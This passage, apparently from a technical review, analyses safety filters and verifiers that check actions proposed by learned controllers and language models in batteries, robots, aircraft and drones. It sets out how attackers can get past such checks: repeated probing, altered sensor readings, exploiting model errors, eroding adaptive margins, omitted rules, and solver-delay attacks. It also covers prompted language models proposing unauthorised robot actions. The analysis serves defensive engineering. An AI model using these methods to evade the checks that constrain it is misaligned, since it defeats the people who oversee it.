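They then trained the robot to play with the filter switched on, and kept it on during the tests. They measured exploitability as the strongest opponent's share of wins minus its share of losses. This was 0.11 for their robot and between 0.54 and 0.75 for eight alternatives. Four of the alternatives got the same filter only after training. The filter made them safer, raising the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These robots had not learned to play with the filter and often proposed actions that it had to override.

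The filter is an approximation. The robot broke a safety rule in 10.0% of simulated games. In real trials against a human, it broke a rule in two of ten as attacker and one of ten as defender. Wu and colleagues prove that the strategies their method aims for cannot be exploited, but only if the opponent also plays safely and the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. They name guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

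The exploitability of 0.11 is also a lower bound, because the opponents came from the nine methods compared and none had trained specifically against the finished robot. An attacker with the critic's parameters could search for situations in which the critic rates a dangerous action as safe.

A learned verifier can also be proven sound. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the usual procedure. One program trains a network to mark out a set of safe states, and a second searches for states where the network breaks the conditions for safety. Any such state goes back into the training data. Once the second program proves that no such states exist, knowing the network's parameters helps an attacker no more than knowing the battery's published import limit. The network must then stay frozen, because retraining would invalidate the proof.

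*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) places a filter of this kind around any controller. Its proof covers a neural approximation of how the system moves under the backup policy, so the guarantee also depends on that approximation's accuracy. If a proof for all states is too difficult, the 2025 method checks only the states the system could reach next, at runtime. Some researchers omit the proof. Wan and colleagues point out that the experiments behind one method for training such filters never checked the network, so the method's theorem does not apply to it.

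### When secrecy helps

Secrecy adds no protection against violations if the verifier is sound. If it is unsound, the value of secrecy depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker learns from each one.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an attacker's blind proposals would exploit an error in the battery verifier, and the attacker submits one proposal an hour. The chance of at least one success in 30 days is

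$$1 - 0.999^{720} \approx 0.51.$$

If the verifier is frozen, the attacker can then reuse the same exploit whenever similar conditions return. Secrecy has delayed the failure by about a month. The delay may be shorter in practice, because the attacker also learns from rejections. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the source sees the battery's new state before each proposal and can often work out whether its last action was accepted. An attacker may also be able to practise on a substitute verifier, as attackers of learned controllers can on a substitute critic.

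Secrecy provides protection if something stops the search before it succeeds. An operator who blocked the source after 20 failed attempts would reduce the chance of success in this example to about 2%. This works only if honest sources rarely fail and the attacker cannot return under another name. The first condition is hard to meet with language models. Without a verifier, Gemma-4-12B broke a limit in 98% of the battery runs, even though it was not acting as an attacker. Regular corrections can also end the search if engineers find the errors faster than the attacker does.

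A second, hidden verifier can help reveal exploitation of the first. Wan and colleagues propose scoring a robot controller with the verifier it trained on and with several it has never encountered. If only the score from the training verifier improves, the controller has probably learned to exploit that verifier. The comparison stops being useful once the controller receives feedback from the hidden verifiers, because it can then learn to satisfy them too.

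The verifiers must also have different errors. The false Collatz disproof passed both the Lean kernel and an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because each had its own unrelated error. Nanoda's developers had fixed its error a week before the kernel error became known, so the current version offered protection even though its code was public.

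## Where the protection ends

The proof that no violation gets through depends on four assumptions. The verifier must have accurate data on the system's state, and its model must correctly predict each action's effects. The operator must have written down every rule that matters, and the fallback solver must supply a feasible action in time.

### False readings that reach the verifier

Suppose the source in the four-hour battery example proposes charging 3 kWh in each of the first two hours. The first charge takes the battery from 4 kWh to 7, so the second would overfill it. But an attacker has altered the meter, which now shows 5 kWh. If the verifier reads the same meter as the controller, it calculates that the second charge will bring the battery to 8 kWh and require an import of 5 kWh. Both values are at their limits, so the verifier accepts the action, and the system tries to charge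 the battery to 10 kWh, which is 2 kWh over its capacity.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar weakness in learned models that evaluate other systems. Such an evaluation is of little use unless the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates, because shared data can make the two fail together.

In the battery example, the verifier could detect the false reading from its own records. The battery started with 4 kWh and the system added 3, so 5 kWh cannot be right. But real batteries lose some energy, so these records become less accurate over time, and an attacker could hide small errors within that inaccuracy.

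A reading may also be correct but out of date. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes simulations in which humanoid robots received noisy or delayed information about obstacles. The paper reports that delays affected both safety and task performance, while the effect of noise differed between filters. These results are preliminary.

### Acting safely for every possible state

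*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from images or other measurements. The filter assumes that an attacker can change each number in the measurement by at most $\varepsilon$. It then computes every state consistent with that measurement and limit, rather than relying on a single estimate.

At each step, a verification program computes the lowest and highest estimates that the network could give for any measurement within $\varepsilon$ of the received one. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error. The resulting set $\bar X$ must contain the true state, as long as the attacker changes the measurement by no more than $\varepsilon$.

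The filter then needs to know which states are safe. Let $H(s)$ be a safety value, calculated in advance, that is at least zero when some choice of actions can keep the system within its limits from state $s$ despite the worst disturbances $d$. The filter executes a proposed action $a$ only if

$$\min_{s \in \bar X,\; d} H\big(f(s,a,d)\big) \ge 0.$$

If the action fails this test, the filter picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

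Even that action may fail the test, because $\bar X$ can include states that are already unsafe. The true state can still stay safe if $\bar X$ is small enough that, near the edge of the safe region, one direction of control helps in every possible state. For example, if all of an aircraft's possible positions are near the left edge of a runway, a full right turn is at least as good as any other action. But if it could be near either edge, no single turn suits both cases.

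Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Altered camera images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, it stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the altered images. For a few metres, the set of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn.

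A second experiment compares the filter more directly with a verifier that treats its input as correct. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from measured distances to four landmarks, which an attacker altered. A standard filter that used the same kind of safety calculation, but treated the estimated position as correct, did not keep every run within the limits. Rober and colleagues report that their filter kept the vehicle within the limits in all 20 runs shown for each of two landmark layouts. It also left a wider margin in places where the attack could distort the estimate more.

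The calculations took 0.032 seconds per step for the aircraft, which acts every 0.1 seconds, and 0.0042 seconds for the landmark task. Calculating $H$ beforehand takes more computation, because the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The proof also covers only systems with one control input, so Rober and colleagues split the landmark task into two such systems.

This protection also costs money when nobody is attacking. Suppose the battery meter may be off by up to 1 kWh in either direction. The verifier must assume that a reading of 6 kWh could mean anything from 5 to 7, so it can allow at most 1 kWh of charging. Even if every reading is correct, the battery can fill only to 7 kWh and must keep 1 kWh at the end. The lowest possible bill rises from 2.40 to 3.10, or 29%.

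If the meter could be off by 4 kWh, a reading of 4 kWh could mean the battery is full or empty. The verifier could then approve neither charging nor discharging, even though the house needs at least 1 kWh from the battery in hour three. The method therefore works against small changes to the reading, but not against an intruder who can make the meter show any value.

### Small aircraft with poor satellite navigation

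*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared two uses for a worst-case estimate of the state. The study simulated about 65 delivery drones that share routes and change speed to stay at least 100 metres apart. An attacker altered the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres and their speed readings by up to 2 metres per second, so that drones on a collision course appeared safely separated.

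Action filtering and observation filtering both assume that nearby drones are closer, and approaching faster, than they appear. Action filtering tests the controller's chosen action against a hand-written safety condition in that worst case and replaces the action if it fails. Observation filtering gives the controller the worst case as input and uses the action it chooses.

Action filtering made no measurable difference. Observation filtering reduced the average number of near-collisions (two drones within 100 metres of each other) from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. Zongo and Wei attribute these results to the time span each method covers. The safety condition covered only the next second, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps.

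Observation filtering works only if the controller responds sensibly to danger, so this result does not justify leaving the decision to the controller. A hostile source would ignore the corrected input. For an untrusted source, the verifier itself needs the worst-case state and a check that looks far enough ahead.

The filter's protection also depended on how much navigation error it assumed. When it assumed only 10% of the maximum error, near-collisions were still frequent when the real error exceeded about 25% of the maximum. Assuming 70% worked well over most of the range, but with perfect navigation it raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. Zongo and Wei also assumed that the attacker could not alter the drones' headings. Altering them could make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

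### When the model predicts wrongly

A verifier with accurate readings can still predict an action's effects incorrectly. In the test described earlier, Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the verifier's predictions and saw no violations in 100 runs at each error level. The table shows how much the errors reduced speed and raised costs. Each error was equally likely to take any value up to the stated limit.

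| Largest error, share of range | Solver calls avoided | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.5% | 0.0077 |
| 2% | 60.2% | 0.0129 |
| 5% | 55.7% | 0.0159 |
| 10% | 51.5% | 0.0200 |
| 20% | 44.5% | 0.0188 |

The system avoided fewer solver calls because errors led the verifier to reject some feasible actions. Suppose an action in the four-hour example would fill the battery to exactly 8 kWh. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so the verifier would reject this feasible action half the time. Regret rose even though the solver made more of the decisions, perhaps because the errors broke plans into more segments, each with its own cost allowance.

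The absence of violations is harder to explain. Errors of up to 20% of the battery's range are errors of up to 1.6 kWh. If an action would overfill the battery by 0.4 kWh, the verifier accepts it whenever the error lowers its prediction by at least 0.4. The probability is

$$\frac{1.6 - 0.4}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.375.$$

An attacker with ten independent opportunities of this kind would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Zhou and colleagues conclude that errors reduce speed instead of safety, but this therefore cannot hold in general, as their counterexample about learned scores also implies.

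The most likely explanation is still that the source proposed nothing infeasible. The fixed list of battery actions may also have helped, if every infeasible action on it broke a limit by more than the largest error. Any infeasible proposals may also have broken a limit that the noisy prediction did not affect. In the four-hour example, the import depends on the load and the action, so an error in the stored energy would not hide an excessive import.

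Zhou and colleagues do not name the source in this test or report how many infeasible actions it proposed, so the explanation remains uncertain. They tested their violation-seeking attacker only against the exact verifier. Testing it against the noisy verifier would show how much protection remains.

### Leaving room for model errors

A safety margin removes the problem if the engineers know how large the errors can be. If predictions of the stored energy can be wrong by at most 1.6 kWh, the verifier can keep the true value between 0 and 8 kWh by requiring every prediction to lie between 1.6 and 6.4 kWh. But the battery can then use only 4.8 kWh of its capacity, and the lowest possible bill rises to 3.52, 47% above the original, even if every prediction is exact.

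*Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) gives a general version of this rule for controllers that learn their model from data. At each step, the controller shrinks the permitted region by the current bound on its prediction error. If the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires each plan to end in a safe region, as in the predictive safety filters described earlier.

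*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) instead sets the margin from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. If the error bound holds, an action that meets the tightened limit also meets the true limit with a stated probability. The margin can be narrow where the model is reliable, but an attacker will look for states where the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

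Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this by restricting where the system may go. They train several neural networks to predict the next state. Each network also estimates how much of the outcome is random. For a single state variable, with random variance $\sigma^2$ and variance $v$ between the networks' predictions, the filter requires

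$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v} \ge \xi.$$

The ratio is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they disagree strongly. The threshold $\xi$ sets how much agreement is enough. Every predicted outcome of a plan must stay within the hard limits and in the region where the networks agree.

This stops a controller from exploiting strange predictions where the networks have little data. It does not help if all the networks make the same mistake. The proof rules out that case by assuming that their predictions are accurate on average within the permitted region. Frauenknecht and colleagues report substantially safer learning than with earlier neural-network filters, although their experiments used a simplified version of the method.

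Engineers can also adjust the margin during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare each predicted safety value with the value calculated after the next observation. The filter keeps a record of past overestimates and sets its margin at a quantile of that record. The quantile depends on a rate $\alpha_t$, which changes after every step:

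$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the margin, while a correct step narrows it slightly. Over $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

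This guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, unlike the calibration of the cost check, but it is weak over short periods. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the permitted difference is 0.019 after 1,000 steps but 0.79 after 24, so the error rate on a single day of hourly decisions could be as high as 89%.

An attacker could also weaken the filter before attacking. With the same settings, each step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, so the margin falls to zero after about 180 harmless steps, and the attacker can time a dangerous action for that moment. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft. It limits how often the learned safety value turns out lower than the filter allowed for, but not how often the system fails.

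*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) measures the margin as a total disturbance instead of a limit per step. For each state, it estimates the least total disturbance that could cause a failure while a fallback policy controls the system. When this estimate falls to a chosen budget $D$, the fallback policy takes over. The system stays safe as long as the total disturbance remains below $D$.

This method suits disturbances that are large but occasional. In a simulated crowd, filters that assumed a small limit on the disturbance at each step were not safe enough, and those that assumed a large limit made too little progress. Limiting the total disturbance instead gave a better balance. But a persistent attacker could exhaust any fixed total by adding a small disturbance at every step. The safety proof by So and colleagues also applies only to the exact value, whereas their experiments used a learned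 approximation.

*SAD-Flower* (2025), which uses a learned model to plan a robot's movements, reports that its plans reliably met the limits without an extra margin. Like the noisy-verifier test, this result is about ordinary proposals, whereas an attacker would concentrate on the few states where the missing margin matters.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Suppose the house's owner wants to keep 3 kWh in the battery in case of a power cut, but nobody has entered this as a limit. The cheapest plan leaves the battery empty after hour four. Every action in that plan passes the verifier, and the plan passes the cost check because the fallback solver would do the same. Adding the reserve as a hard limit raises the best bill from 2.40 to 3.60, so the cost check alone would favour plans that use up the reserve.

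Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that an attacker can send a robot on an errand that is physically safe but unauthorised. They add a separate authorisation check. Before the robot starts, the operator signs a digital list of the permitted actions, objects, places and numerical limits. The list also names the robot and expires at a set time.

A language model may propose how to carry out the task, but it cannot change the signed list. One program compares each proposed action with the list, and another checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both checks pass. Text in the robot's camera images may influence the plan, but it cannot authorise a new destination.

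The safety check and the authorisation check catch different things. Chepuri and Srivastava constructed 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe, and the safety check alone accepted all of them. Together, the two checks rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. In 240 further trials with hostile instructions, two language models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the authorisation check rejected every one. Like the other tests in which no unauthorised action got through, this mainly confirms that the program follows its rules, since each of these actions contradicted the signed list.

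A signature prevents an attacker from changing the list but does not ensure that the list is complete. During development, the signed list mistakenly omitted the condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low. The check therefore accepted a language model's proposal to return at another time. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

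The authorisation check also rejects ordinary actions when a signature has expired or a component fails. This prevents unauthorised actions, but it also lets an attacker stop the robot's work by disabling the check. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking for help.

### When the solver has no answer or answers late

The fallback solver cannot help if no feasible action exists. Earlier actions can lead to such a dead end, and so can a change in outside conditions. If the load in hour three of the battery example rose from 6 to 10 kWh, the house would need 5 kWh from a battery that can discharge only 4.

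*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) uses a simplified model of how electricity flows to look for the smallest change in a power grid's loads that leaves no feasible way to run the plants. One calculation searches for small changes that have this effect. Another searches for a control rule that can handle every change up to a certain size. If the smallest harmful change found matches the limit of what the rule can handle, the operator knows exactly how far the loads can move before the solver has no answer.

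A more common problem may be that the solver finishes too late, since an attacker can force a new solve at every step. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow down learned systems, defines a decision's slack as its deadline minus its completion time, so a late decision has negative slack. The survey recommends reporting how many more deadlines a system misses under attack, how far behind it falls, and how long it takes to recover. Zhou and colleagues report only the lost savings.

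Their solver took 27.8 seconds per decision in one set of unit-commitment runs and 11.4 seconds in another. If we ignore the checks, which take much less time, the slack under constant rejection would be as follows:

| Time between decisions | Solver takes 11.4 seconds | Solver takes 27.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59.8 minutes to spare | 59.5 minutes to spare |
| 5 minutes | 289 seconds to spare | 272 seconds to spare |
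| 15 seconds | 3.6 seconds to spare | 12.8 seconds late |
| 5 seconds | 6.4 seconds late | 22.8 seconds late |

For hourly decisions, the attack adds computing time but causes no significant delay. At 15-second intervals with the slower solver, the system would complete only 129 of the 240 decisions due in an hour.

The attack is most harmful when the operator relies on avoiding solver calls to keep up. In the runs with the slower solver, the system normally avoided 63.6% of calls, reducing the average solver time to about 10.1 seconds per decision. If decisions are due every 10.1 to 27.8 seconds, the system keeps up on average in normal operation but falls behind under attack. For the faster solver, with 64.3% of calls avoided, the range is about 4.1 to 11.4 seconds. At these intervals, even in normal operation, the system would have to start some solves early, while an accepted plan is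 still running.

A deadline for a whole schedule can matter even when single decisions are far apart. With the slower solver, a 48-step run takes about 12 minutes with the ordinary rule-based source and about 22 minutes under constant rejection. If the operator must submit the schedule within 15 minutes, constant rejection makes it about 7 minutes late.

A delay of 11.4 to 27.8 seconds would be far too long for a moving vehicle. In that time, the taxiing aircraft in the test by Rober and colleagues would travel 57 to 139 metres, and a delivery drone at 20 metres per second would travel 228 to 556 metres. Vehicle controllers solve different and usually smaller problems, so these figures only show why the same fallback cannot serve every system.

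Delayed decisions can also do harm before a formal deadline passes. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore defines the maximum admissible delay as the longest delay that keeps the control cost below a limit set by the designer.

In the battery example, the added cost alone would be a poor measure of how serious a delay is. Suppose hour three begins before the solver has answered, and the battery stays idle for 27.8 seconds. The delay adds only about 0.012 to the bill, but during that time the house draws 6 kW through a connection that can deliver only 5 kW, which breaks the limit if it applies at every moment. The violation occurs without the verifier approving a forbidden action, because the system has no approved action to execute and the proof does not cover what the hardware does while it waits.

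Constant rejection could leave the system without an action. An operator could prevent this by keeping a feasible plan in reserve, as the black-box version of Simplex does. The solver in the system of Zhou and colleagues plans several steps ahead, but the system executes only the first action and discards the rest. If it stored the remaining actions and checked them again before use, it could follow them whenever a proposal was rejected and the solver had not finished a new plan. The stored plan might cost more if prices or loads had changed, and it would not help if unexpected changes made it infeasible.
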